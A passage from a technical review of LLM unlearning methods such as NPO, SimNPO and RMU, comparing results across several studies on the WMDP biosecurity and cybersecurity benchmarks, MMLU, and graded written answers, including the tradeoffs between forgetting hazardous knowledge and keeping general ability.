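| Fan and colleagues, twelve methods | Llama-3-8B | RMU | Papers | After: 27 | After: 60 |
| Fan and colleagues, twelve methods | Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | Papers | After: 36 | After: 72 |
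| Fan and colleagues, twelve methods | Qwen2.5-14B | RMU | Papers | After: 32 | After: 76 |

The original scores for Zephyr-7B differ by about a point between studies, so small differences across studies mean little. Li and colleagues also used the older, larger set of biology questions. The scores for NPO and SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails* are within the range expected from guessing (22.6% to 27.4%), as is the score for RMU on Llama-3-8B.

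All the NPO results on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B are within five points of chance on the biosecurity questions, a level LLMU could not reach. The loss of general ability varies much more. On the same starting model, NPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 6 points in one study and 15 in another.

### NPO trained on questions

Łucki and colleagues first used NPO alone, but their models quickly diverged and did poorly on general questions, so they added a retain loss with a weight of 0.5. NPO's updates evidently didn't shrink soon enough to preserve the model's other abilities when the subject was this broad.

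The forget set consisted of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the abstracts of papers in the biology set. At ten questions per abstract, they cover roughly 1,000 papers, or 4% of the set. The text to be forgotten was the correct option, including its letter. The retain data was half harmless biology questions and half assistant conversations. Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with β set to 0.05.

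With these settings, NPO stays close to gradient ascent for a long time. At β = 0.05, the weight w on its gradient falls to one half only when an answer has lost 22 nats of log-probability, which makes it about 3.5 billion times less probable than before. For a 15-token answer, that is about 1.5 nats per token. The retain loss therefore probably did much to keep the model from collapsing.

The generated questions also copied the benchmark's layout, including the opening line that introduces multiple-choice questions about biology, which makes both scores harder to interpret. MMLU uses the same layout, and half the retain data trained the model to answer correctly in it, so the MMLU score of 52.1% may overstate the model's general ability. The model may also have learned from NPO to do badly on a certain kind of question about dangerous biology, which is easier than losing the knowledge.

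Łucki and colleagues' early trials give some support to that second worry. When they trained the model only with or only without Zephyr's chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), its behaviour in the other format didn't change. If this training had removed the knowledge from the weights, the model should have done badly in both formats. They got round the problem by adding the template to a random half of the examples, and the final biology model scored about 30% without the template and 32.1% with it.

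However, NPO's effect applied to dangerous biology quite generally, at least in the question layouts used in training. Training on questions about some 1,000 abstracts brought accuracy close to chance on 1,273 questions that experts had written for a different purpose. Memorising which answers to avoid could not have produced that result. A model that recognised the right answers and avoided them would score below 25%, and this one scored above that.

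The DPO row shows that accuracy near chance can't by itself distinguish NPO from refusal training. Łucki and colleagues included DPO as an example of ordinary safety training. They trained for two epochs on similar generated questions, with a refusal as the preferred response and the correct option as the rejected one. The model then scored 27.9% on WMDP-Bio, slightly lower than with NPO. Comparing only the four answer letters is meant to keep refusals from affecting the score, but it didn't do so here, presumably because DPO lowered the probability of the correct letter as well as teaching the model to refuse. DPO also lowered MMLU by 8.4 points, more than NPO did, so NPO had the better tradeoff between the two scores.

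### NPO trained on papers

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan and colleagues found no public code for NPO on WMDP, so they adapted their code for TOFU. They trained on plain biosecurity text for 125 steps, with unrelated text as the retain set and a retain weight of 5. They tried learning rates from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and values of β from 0.05 to 7.5.

NPO removed nearly all of Zephyr's lead over chance on WMDP-Bio, but it also removed 15 of the 34 points by which the model beat chance on MMLU. Fan and colleagues call its preservation of general ability "slightly lower" than RMU's, which understates a gap of 13 points. NPO removed more of the biosecurity knowledge than LLMU did, but left MMLU accuracy at about the same level, 44% against LLMU's 45.2%.

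SimNPO forgot as much as NPO and kept four more points of MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a four-point gap is too large to be sampling noise in the test, though a second training run might produce a different gap. SimNPO's larger values of β may help, because they slow its updates more once forgetting begins. At β = 5, a rise in an example's loss from 2.0 to 2.2 nats per token cuts that example's weight in the update by more than 60%. Fan and colleagues say that the model inevitably loses some general ability under both methods, because both drive it away from its original predictions, and that the problem is especially clear on WMDP.

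The twelve-method comparison shows the same pattern on Llama-3-8B. Each method trained for 125 steps in batches of four, or about 500 passages. The hyperparameter search covered learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, retain weights from 1 to 5 and, for NPO, β from 0.01 to 0.1. NPO and RMU finished one point apart on WMDP-Bio, but NPO scored 14 points lower on MMLU. Since unlearning is unlikely to have raised RMU's MMLU score, NPO must have lowered the original model's score by at least about 14 points.

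Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe NPO's performance on multiple-choice tests of general ability as comparable to that of RMU and similar methods. Their description covers MMLU, a test of mathematics and a test of common misconceptions. On MMLU alone, "comparable" is hard to defend, since the 14-point gap is 40% of RMU's margin over chance.

These results don't fit the expectation that NPO would stall on long passages and leave accuracy well above chance. The training code may average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which would keep w near 1 and make NPO nearly the same as GradDiff. Consistent with this, GradDiff finishes within about a point of NPO on both tests when each method trains Zephyr-7B on the biology papers for 125 steps. Alternatively, the first few steps, when NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's, may do most of the damage, and training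 on a retain set unrelated to virology might never repair it.

It is also not obvious how training on papers affects the choice between A, B, C and D, which is not part of the loss. In the twelve-method comparison, Fan and colleagues measured the logits that Llama-3-8B gave to the four letters and to its own most likely next tokens. After NPO, the four letters had similarly low logits, far below those of the tokens that began the model's actual, malformed output. The evaluator ignores those tokens and picks the letter with the highest logit, so when the four are nearly equal, the result is close to a guess. After RMU, the logits were more like the original model's, but the letters ranked in a different order.

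So the models that scored 28% and 27% are rather different. NPO scores low on the hazardous questions because it suppresses all the answers, right and wrong. That is a more general failure than forgetting which answer is right, so the loss on MMLU is less surprising.

### Why the cost differs between studies

Two NPO models trained from Zephyr-7B scored differently on MMLU after unlearning: Łucki and colleagues' model scored 52.1%, and the one in *Simplicity Prevails* scored 44%. Several differences in training could explain the gap, but the most obvious ones would favor the *Simplicity Prevails* model.

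Łucki and colleagues used a learning rate at least twice as high and showed the model about 10,000 questions three times. Their retain weight was 0.5, while the other was 5. More training and a lower retain weight should both do more damage, yet their model was damaged less. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, because the size of the forget loss depends on the length of the text and on β, but the tenfold difference still suggests that something else explains the result.

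The form of the forget set is a more likely explanation for why unlearning from papers damages general ability more than unlearning from questions. When NPO trains on a paper, the loss lowers the probability of every token in it, and most of those tokens are ordinary English or ordinary science. When it trains on a question, the question is only the prompt, and the loss acts on just the dozen or so tokens of the answer.

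The retain sets also differ. One was general prose, which gives a model no practice at answering questions, while Łucki and colleagues' contained thousands of questions in MMLU's layout. This practice could account for some of the eight points without any difference in what the two models know. It would have helped mainly with the layout, because most of MMLU's 57 subjects have nothing to do with biology.

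Finally, the model in *Simplicity Prevails* ended about three points lower on WMDP-Bio. If the last few points of forgetting do the most damage to general ability, they explain part of the gap in MMLU. Neither study varied the form of the forget set while holding the rest constant, so how much each of these three causes contributed remains a guess. Still, NPO got its best result on Zephyr-7B with question-answer pairs for both the forget set and the retain set, which is a fairly strong hint for anyone choosing a recipe.

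### How much the choice of layers explains

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one or two points in both studies. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan and colleagues say RMU did better than NPO and SimNPO because it updates only layers 5, 6 and 7, while the other two methods update the entire model.

This has a plausible explanation. If 29 layers stay unchanged and the three that change still produce nearly the same activations on harmless text, the rest of the model will handle that text as before. RMU's retain loss trains the model to keep those activations nearly the same. CUT's result is also consistent with this explanation, since it updates only the feedforward parts of three layers and lowered the score by 1.5 points.

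But restricting the update isn't enough to preserve general ability. Li and colleagues ran LLMU with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the model still lost 13 points on MMLU. The number of layers updated also doesn't explain the difference between the two NPO results. Łucki and colleagues list no restriction to particular layers in their NPO settings, yet their model lost well under half as much as the one in *Simplicity Prevails*.

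RMU and NPO also differ in their forget and retain losses. Separating the two explanations would require running NPO on layers 5 to 7 alone, which *Simplicity Prevails* doesn't include. NPO might not work well there, since Wang and colleagues found most of gradient ascent's side effects in the shallow layers, and layers 5 to 7 are in the first quarter of the model.

### Which method forgets more

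Results differ on whether NPO or RMU removes more biology knowledge. NPO is ahead by six points in *Simplicity Prevails*. In Łucki and colleagues' results, the two methods differ by 0.4 points, or five questions out of 1,273. RMU is ahead by one point on Llama-3-8B and by four on Qwen2.5-14B.

These rankings mostly reflect which settings each group chose. Every method here has settings that trade one score against the other, and a team that reports a single model has picked one point on that trade-off. Łucki and colleagues used the RMU checkpoint that CAIS had released, without tuning it. Its developers had already chosen a setting that largely preserved the MMLU score. That checkpoint had also lost cybersecurity knowledge, while the NPO model in the same table had unlearned only biology, so RMU's one-point loss on MMLU came from removing two subjects.

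Comparing MMLU scores between models that forgot about equally is more informative, and two pairs are suitable. On Zephyr-7B, the NPO model scored 29.5% on the biosecurity questions and 52.1% on MMLU, while the RMU model scored 29.9% and 57.1%. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model scored 28% and 46%, while the RMU model scored 27% and 60%. RMU's MMLU score was therefore 5 points higher in the first pair and 14 points higher in the second.

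The smaller gap comes from the study in which NPO had questions to train on and a retain set that resembled MMLU. The larger gap comes from a study that used plain papers and Wikitext for both methods, close to the recipe Li and colleagues chose because it suited their own activation-based method. NPO may be further from its best settings in that study. *Simplicity Prevails* and the twelve-method comparison also come from the same group at Michigan State University, so their agreement about how much general ability NPO loses is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be. The order on Llama-3-8B in particular could change if another team tuned the two methods differently.

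In the twelve-method comparison, Fan and colleagues varied the retain weight for RMU and SimNPO and plotted forgetting against general ability. This sweep is better evidence than a single pair of results. RMU forgot more as long as general ability stayed at a reasonable level. SimNPO could be pushed to forget more thoroughly, but its general ability then fell faster. The sweep shows that RMU's advantage doesn't depend on one setting, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be on WMDP-Bio and MMLU alone. Each axis averages multiple-choice scores with scores for written answers, which are worse for SimNPO because of the quality of its text.

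A developer who cares about both scores would choose RMU on this evidence. An argument for NPO would need evidence that isn't in the table, such as how hard it is to recover the removed knowledge.

### What small models show about larger ones

Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. The largest model in the table is Yi-34B. Li and colleagues ran only CUT on it, because LLMU, SCRUB and SSD had done so poorly on Zephyr-7B. CUT lowered Yi-34B's WMDP-Bio score from 76.3% to 30.9%, removing about the same share of its lead over chance as on Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU score fell by 3.9 points, or about 8% of its lead over chance, while Zephyr-7B's fell by 1.5 points, or about 4%.

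The largest model tested with NPO is Qwen2.5-14B, which Fan and colleagues used to check whether their main comparison of NPO and RMU held on another architecture. The gap in MMLU narrowed to 4 points, but both methods removed less hazardous knowledge than in the main comparison, and NPO still left the model 11 points above chance on the biosecurity questions. NPO may have preserved more general ability because it removed less of the hazardous knowledge. Qwen also differs from Llama in its training data and design, so we can't attribute the change to size. The narrow gap is partly an artefact of multiple choice, since NPO did far worse than RMU when Qwen had to write out its answers.

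Some findings from small models should carry over to larger ones. NPO without a retain loss collapsed, and the NPO loss would have no stopping point in a larger model either. Training on papers differs from training on answers because the loss acts on different tokens, which is true at any model size. Small models also need little enough compute to make the sweeps required for a fair comparison practical.

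The settings don't carry over from one model to another. Li and colleagues searched the same range of retain weights for both models and chose 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Using the Zephyr-7B value on Yi-34B would have given the retain loss about 700 times the weight that worked best. Comparisons on larger models therefore need tuning from scratch, and each run takes more compute.

The loss of general ability is even harder to predict. A larger model contains more hazardous knowledge to begin with. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP-Bio in Li and colleagues' tests, 16 points above Zephyr-7B. A larger model also contains more of the surrounding biology, from which it might infer an answer that unlearning had removed. To keep such a model at chance, unlearning might have to remove some of that surrounding knowledge too, and MMLU would then fall further than it did at seven billion parameters.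 But a larger model may also store dangerous and harmless biology more separately, which would make selective removal easier. The results for Yi-34B slightly favor the first possibility, but they come from one model and a method that RMU has since replaced.

All the models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, and all of them answered with a single letter. Current models often reason at length before they answer. Such a model could fail to rank the right letter first but still reach the right answer through reasoning, and the WMDP-Bio scores collected so far for gradient ascent and NPO would not show this.

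## Cybersecurity questions: smaller drops and transfer between domains

Before unlearning, models with seven or eight billion parameters answer about 42% to 44% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with about 65% of the biology questions. Unlearning can therefore lower their cybersecurity scores by at most about 19 points before they reach chance.

### A shorter scale

In the scores Li and colleagues first reported, the original Zephyr-7B got 42.9% on the cyber questions and 65.5% on the biology questions, where chance is 25%. A five-point difference between two methods is therefore 28% of the model's original lead over chance in cyber, but only 12% in biology. The larger number of cyber questions partly offsets this by reducing sampling error. For a model that scores 30%, the 95% sampling error is about ±2.0 points on the 1,987 cyber questions and ±2.5 points on the 1,273 biology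 questions, or 11% of the original lead in cyber and 6% in biology.

Differences in test setup add more error. Two studies tested the same released RMU version of Zephyr-7B on the cyber questions. Łucki and colleagues measured 27.7%, down from 42.6% for the original model, while Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured 30.4%, down from 41.8%. The RMU version had therefore lost 85% of the original's lead over chance in the first study and 68% in the second. In biology, the corresponding figures are 88% and 84%. Łucki and colleagues call the cyber results more volatile and put them in an appendix.

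In Li and colleagues' tests, Yi-34B scored only 2.9 points higher than the smaller Zephyr-7B on the cyber questions, but 10.8 points higher on the biology questions. Many of the cyber questions are about assembly code or binary files, and answering them probably takes skills that both models lacked.

### Scores after unlearning

Two further studies ran these methods on Zephyr-7B. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested each method with and without an extra loss term that pushes the model's representations of forget-set text away from those of retain-set text. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a loss that penalises each token more when the model is more confident in it, and compared it with older methods, mostly without a retain set.

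The table shows accuracy before any attack and without either group's addition. The last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy that each model lost, counting a score of 25% or lower as a 100% loss. Li and colleagues used the older, larger set of cyber questions and applied unlearning to both subjects at once.

| Study | Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | Lead lost, cyber / MMLU (%) |
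| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 42.9 → 38.2 | 58.5 → 45.2 | 26 / 40 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 42.9 → 38.4 | 58.5 → 53.7 | 25 / 14 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SSD | 42.9 → 34.0 | 58.5 → 41.5 | 50 / 51 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | CUT | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 100 / 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Yi-34B | CUT | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 80 / 8 |
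| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 42.6 → 32.2 | 58.1 → 55.3 | 59 / 8 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 42.6 → 27.7 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 85 / 3 |
| Tang and Khanna | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff | 44.0 → 26.2 | 58.1 → 48.6 | 94 / 29 |
| Tang and Khanna | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 44.0 → 33.1 | 58.1 → 53.1 | 57 / 15 |
| Tang and Khanna | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 44.0 → 28.9 | 58.1 → 52.6 | 79 / 17 |
| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 44.0 → 33.8 | 58.1 → 48.8 | 54 / 28 |
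| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | NPO, 1 epoch | 44.0 → 40.1 | 58.1 → 56.8 | 20 / 4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | NPO, 3 epochs | 44.0 → 36.9 | 58.1 → 55.3 | 37 / 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO, 1 epoch | 44.0 → 34.2 | 58.1 → 54.3 | 51 / 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO, 2 epochs | 44.0 → 25.5 | 58.1 → 28.8 | 97 / 88 |
| Yang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 83 / 3 |
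| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 41.8 → 32.5 | 58.7 → 42.3 | 55 / 49 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 41.8 → 34.0 | 58.7 → 47.4 | 46 / 34 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 41.8 → 30.4 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 68 / 3 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | NPO | 44.4 → 36.2 | 60.1 → 49.0 | 42 / 32 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 44.4 → 27.6 | 60.1 → 37.1 | 87 / 65 |
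| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 44.4 → 26.6 | 60.1 → 23.0 | 92 / 100 |

Every NPO model in the table scores at least 32% on the cyber questions, so each keeps at least two-fifths of the original model's lead. Łucki and colleagues used the same learning rate, β, retain weight and number of epochs for both subjects, but removed nearly 90% of the lead in biology and only 59% in cyber.

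SimNPO can lower scores on the cyber questions further. Tang and Khanna's SimNPO model scored 28.9% on them and 52.6% on MMLU, compared with published figures of 28.2% and 57.1% for RMU. The two models forgot about the same amount, but RMU kept 4.5 more points of general ability, close to the 5-point gap between RMU and Łucki and colleagues' NPO in biology. Tang and Khanna copied the RMU figures instead of running the model again, so some of the gap could come from differences in test setup.

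Their extra loss term reduced the cyber score to 26.0% for SimNPO and 31.8% for NPO, and MMLU stayed within a point of its earlier value in both cases. The NPO result also needed half the usual retain weight, so the new term may not explain all of the improvement. With GradDiff, the term raised MMLU from 48.6% to 53.0% and left the cyber score almost unchanged at 26.8%.

Tang and Khanna also combine the two results into one number, the harmonic mean of MMLU accuracy and the share of the cyber lead removed. NPO gets 0.55, SimNPO 0.63 and RMU 0.68. The two scores are more useful separately, because a model so damaged that it guesses on both tests would still get a combined score of 0.40, with the whole cyber lead removed and an MMLU accuracy of 0.25.

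The studies disagree about how well SimNPO works, which affects the case for newer methods. Yang and colleagues' method scored 28.7% on the cyber questions and 53.0% on MMLU. It forgot much more than their SimNPO model, but its results are almost the same as those of Tang and Khanna's SimNPO model. Unlike Tang and Khanna's model, Yang and colleagues' method did not train on a retain set, so the new loss may still be useful when none is available.

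RMU also failed once, in Diamant and colleagues' cyber run on Llama-3-8B, where it left MMLU at 23.0%, below chance. They had chosen a learning rate ten times the one they used for biology. RMU's good results on Zephyr-7B mostly come from one carefully tuned checkpoint, and another team can't count on similar results with a different model.

### How one more epoch ruined a model

Yang and colleagues' SimNPO runs show how quickly training can go wrong. The second epoch lowered the model's accuracy from 34.2% to 25.5% on the cyber questions and from 54.3% to 28.8% on MMLU. A model that scores 28.8% on MMLU can barely answer questions on any subject, so its low cyber score is not evidence of selective forgetting.

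A better stopping point may lie between the two, but it would depend on the subject. In biology, two epochs with the same settings left MMLU at 47.4%.

NPO had the opposite problem and slowed down early, as expected from the NPO formula for long texts. Its first epoch removed 3.9 points of cyber accuracy, and the next two together removed only 3.2. Yang and colleagues trained on passages of up to 512 tokens with β = 0.05. At 512 tokens, a drop in log-probability of 0.2 nats per token cuts the weight on NPO's gradient to about 0.01, if the code sums log-probabilities over the passage. Adding a retain loss slowed forgetting further and left the cyber score at 39.6%.

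The biology results left open whether RMU preserves general ability because it updates only a few layers, and these runs help answer that. Yang and colleagues restricted every method to the layers that RMU updates. When they trained RMU without a retain set, it scored 24.6% on the cyber questions and 25.5% on MMLU, so updating few layers didn't protect its general ability. With a retain set, it kept MMLU at 57.8% in the same comparison, so the retain loss must account for most of the preserved ability.

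In the biology runs, gradient ascent took both biology and MMLU accuracy to chance, while NPO on the same layers lowered the biology score by only one point. The choice of layers therefore doesn't explain why NPO removed so little knowledge either. The main difference between the two losses is NPO's shrinking weight.

### What happens to the other subject

If unlearning were selective, training a model to forget cybersecurity would not affect its knowledge of biology, and vice versa. Łucki and colleagues trained separate models for the two subjects and tested each on both. They did the same with DPO, their example of refusal training. The table gives accuracy in percent without the chat template. The figures differ slightly from their main results because they come from separate evaluations.

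| Method | Subject to forget | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | None | 64.4 | 42.6 | Not given | 58.1 |
| NPO | Cybersecurity | 62.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 | 55.3 |
| NPO | Biology | 29.7 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO | Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | Biology | 27.6 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 49.2 |

NPO training on cybersecurity was fairly selective. It removed 59% of the model's lead on the cyber questions, but only 6% on biology and 8% on MMLU.

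Training on biology with NPO lowered the cyber score by 5.7 points, more than half of the 10.4 points that training on cybersecurity removed. General damage to the model explains only part of this drop, because the model lost 32% of its lead over random guessing on the cyber questions but 18% on MMLU.

The layout of the training questions may explain some of the rest. Questions in both sets open with the same line except for the name of the subject, so a model that learns to avoid correct answers to hazardous biology questions may do the same on cyber questions in that layout. The DPO results support this, since DPO brought the cyber score to about the same level whether it trained on biology or cyber questions, and the biology version also scored close to chance on chemistry. Alternatively, the original model may have been less sure of its cyber answers, so that even a small disturbance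 changed many of them. The results in the table aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A drop of five or six points on WMDP-Cyber after NPO is weak evidence that a model has lost cyber knowledge in particular, because biology training alone can produce a drop that large.

In Diamant and colleagues' results, NPO and SimNPO have the same MMLU scores in the cyber table as in the biology table, to four decimal places. For Zephyr-7B, this is because they downloaded one public checkpoint for each method and tested it on both subjects. For Llama-3-8B, they trained the models themselves, with the same settings for both subjects. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match so exactly for both methods, so they probably used one model per method there too. They tuned RMU on Llama-3-8B separately for each subject, and its MMLU scores differ between the two tables.

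The public checkpoints come from the Michigan State group behind *Simplicity Prevails*. *Simplicity Prevails* doesn't state which texts they were trained on, but its NPO experiment used only biosecurity text. The NPO checkpoint's scores on biology and MMLU are close to the published ones. If it is the model from that experiment, its cyber score of 32.5% measures transfer from biology. The SimNPO checkpoint is harder to identify. Its MMLU score matches the published one, but it scored 45.6% in biology, where the paper reports 26%.

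After NPO, Zephyr-7B lost 55% of its lead over random guessing on the cyber questions and 49% on MMLU, so general damage could account for nearly all of the cyber drop. Łucki and colleagues' NPO model lost a similar share on the cyber questions but only 8% on MMLU, which is much better evidence of selective forgetting.

### Knowledge that defenders also need

Poor selectivity is especially harmful in cybersecurity because defenders use most of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues tried to limit the overlap by writing questions mainly about offensive components, such as the payload of a cyberweapon. But the benchmark also covers tools such as Metasploit and BloodHound, which security teams use to find weaknesses in their own networks. Analysts read assembly code to work out what malware does. One of the keywords that Li and colleagues used to steer CUT was "penetration testing",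 a job in which people attack a client's systems with permission.

CUT also damaged Zephyr-7B's introductory knowledge of computer security. The model's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell sharply, although it still did well on the college computer science questions. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the Wikitext retain set.

The benefit of removing cybersecurity knowledge is also less certain. Li and colleagues point out that finding a weakness and writing an exploit can take a skilled attacker years, but much less skilled people can use the exploit once someone adds it to a widely available toolkit. Unlearning might make exploits harder to develop without doing much to prevent their use. Methods also achieve larger drops in biology, and fewer people need that knowledge for defensive work, so biology looks like the better target for removal.

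WMDP-Cyber also doesn't test whether a model can carry out an attack. An agent that can read documentation and try commands until one works may not need to remember the facts that the multiple-choice questions cover. So a lower score wouldn't by itself show that unlearning had made the agent worse at attacking a network.

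## Damage to generated text and to closely related knowledge

WMDP and MMLU are both scored by comparing a model's logits for four answer letters, so a model can do fairly well on MMLU and still be unable to write a sentence. MMLU is also a poor measure of knowledge close to the hazardous material, because its 57 subjects include only a few questions on virology or computer security. Detecting these two kinds of damage requires grading the unlearned model's writing and testing the model on safe questions closely related to the subject it was meant to forget.

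### Grading written answers

In the twelve-method comparison, Fan and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write out its answers to the hazardous questions. A second model, trained to detect whether one statement follows from another, then classified each answer as entailing the reference answer, contradicting it or doing neither. The entailment score is the share of answers classified as entailing the reference, so a lower score should mean more forgetting. Each prompt began with two examples of the expected short format, so that poor formatting alone wouldn't lower the score.

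The table gives the scores from three judges. TAR is a version of RMU made to resist later fine-tuning, while DPO and IDK+AP train the model to refuse.

| Method | Small entailment model | Large entailment model | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
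| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The judges agree closely, and sampling error is small. With the small entailment model, the 95% interval is 0.01 to 0.03 for NPO and 0.14 to 0.18 for RMU. Taken at face value, these results mean that NPO removed far more knowledge than RMU, even though their final multiple-choice scores were one point apart.

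In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model's written answer repeats the letter and wording of one of the four options. If the models saw the options every time, one that had forgotten the subject completely could still score about 0.25 by copying an option at random. NPO's score of 0.02 is far below that, so lost knowledge alone would not explain it, and the NPO model must have been failing to write any of the options, right or wrong.

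In the printed example, both unlearned models chose the same wrong letter on multiple choice. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model kept repeating one meaningless fragment, and the RMU model produced a string of ordinary words unrelated to the question. RMU's score of 0.16 is also below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so at least a third of its answers probably weren't usable options.

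The logits are consistent with this explanation. NPO lowers the logits of all four answer letters, so a written answer goes wrong from its first token, while RMU mostly changes how the letters rank.

A refusal would also score close to zero, as IDK+AP's 0.07 suggests, because "I don't know" doesn't entail anything about a virus. A low entailment score could therefore come from a model that has lost its knowledge of one subject, one that declines to discuss it, or one that can't write at all. To separate these cases, researchers have to look at what the model writes about other subjects.

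### Instructions and arithmetic

Fan and colleagues used two tests for this. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and GSM8K consists of school-level word problems that the model has to work through in writing. On Llama-3-8B, NPO did much worse than RMU on these tests. The same thing happened on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | Form of answer | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
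| MathQA | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Written | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | Written | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Hazardous questions, entailment score | Written | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The two mathematics tests give the clearest comparison. The NPO model scores two points below the RMU model on MathQA, where it picks an answer, and 90 points below on the test where it has to write out a solution. The NPO model probably still has most of the relevant knowledge but can't produce a long enough run of sensible text to use it. If NPO had deleted the model's arithmetic, its MathQA score would probably have fallen much further below RMU's.

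NPO's entailment score on Qwen supports this, because 0.28 is about what a model would get by copying out options at random. This NPO model could apparently still write a short phrase. Small faults build up over a longer text. If each token had a 5% chance of derailing the answer, a five-token answer would survive 77% of the time and a 100-token solution less than 1% of the time. (The 5% is only an illustration, not a measurement.)

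Fan and colleagues also rank the twelve methods by their average rank on four measures, one of which is the entailment score on hazardous questions. A method that ruins the model's writing gets the best score on that measure. SimNPO ranks highest among the likelihood-lowering methods, partly because of its entailment score of 0.00. RMU ranks highest overall without that advantage.

### Ratings by a judge model

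Another way to measure the quality of text is to have a strong language model grade it. Li and colleagues did this with MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions, using GPT-4 as the judge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 and the CUT version 7.20. The LLMU version scored 1.00, the lowest possible mark, even though it retained most of the hazardous knowledge.

SCRUB, the method similar to GradDiff, scores 7.09 on MT-Bench in the main results but 1.43 in an appendix, where its WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores are each only 1.8 points lower. One of the MT-Bench figures may be a mistake. If both are right, two versions of the model with nearly the same multiple-choice scores differ by more than five points in conversation, and a developer tracking only MMLU would have had little warning of the damage.

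Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded a wider set of methods on Zephyr-7B in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*. They propose training a model to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and, if it does, to refuse with an explanation. To compare this with older methods, they had DeepSeek's reasoning model rate written answers from 0 to 10. Three of the ratings, for relevance, rejection and helpfulness, apply to hazardous questions and reward a clear, useful refusal. NPO scored 0.17, 0.00 and 0.00 on these after biology unlearning, which means only that it produced no such refusals.

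The other three ratings cover the readability, specificity and logic of the model's answers to MMLU questions, so they measure how well it writes about ordinary subjects after unlearning.

| Method | Readability, after biology | Specificity, after biology | Logic, after biology | Readability, after cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 5.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
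| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 | 4.02 |

Models trained with gradient ascent and GradDiff no longer produced readable text. Asked when the State of Israel was established, the GradDiff model printed a long row of slashes and asterisks. The two models' accuracies also match each other to four decimal places on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU. The simplest explanation is that both models answered every question with the same letter.

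NPO did slightly better, but these runs pushed unlearning much further than those in other studies. MMLU fell to 23.2% after biology unlearning and 25.5% after cyber unlearning, whereas other groups' NPO versions of Zephyr-7B kept it between 42% and 57%. The ratings therefore come from NPO models that had already collapsed, and don't show how well a more carefully trained one would write.

Even this NPO model could sometimes write fluently. It answered a question about bacteria with a run of line breaks, but when Liao and colleagues translated the question into Spanish, it produced several grammatical English sentences about a surgical patient. These sentences don't answer the question, but they suggest that the model could still write and that English biology questions triggered the breakdown. Liao and colleagues take the output as a sign that the knowledge survived, but it is weaker evidence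 for that.

RMU's readability score of 7.15 is the strangest result in the table, since it is well above the original model's 5.53. RMU's retain loss only keeps activations close to the original model's, so there is no obvious reason for the answers to improve. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the increase. When Liao and colleagues switched the judge to Qwen3-plus, the average ratings for their own method on the TOFU benchmark changed by at most 0.56 points.

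Both RMU rows list an MMLU accuracy of 57.10%, which matches the published figure for the released RMU checkpoint, a single model that had unlearned both subjects. Liao and colleagues may have copied that figure from the earlier paper. But if they graded the released checkpoint both times, the same model got 7.15 for readability in one set of answers to MMLU questions and 4.02 in the other. With ratings that unstable, we could still use them to distinguish readable text from broken text, but not to rank two models that both write readable text.

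### Nearby subjects in MMLU

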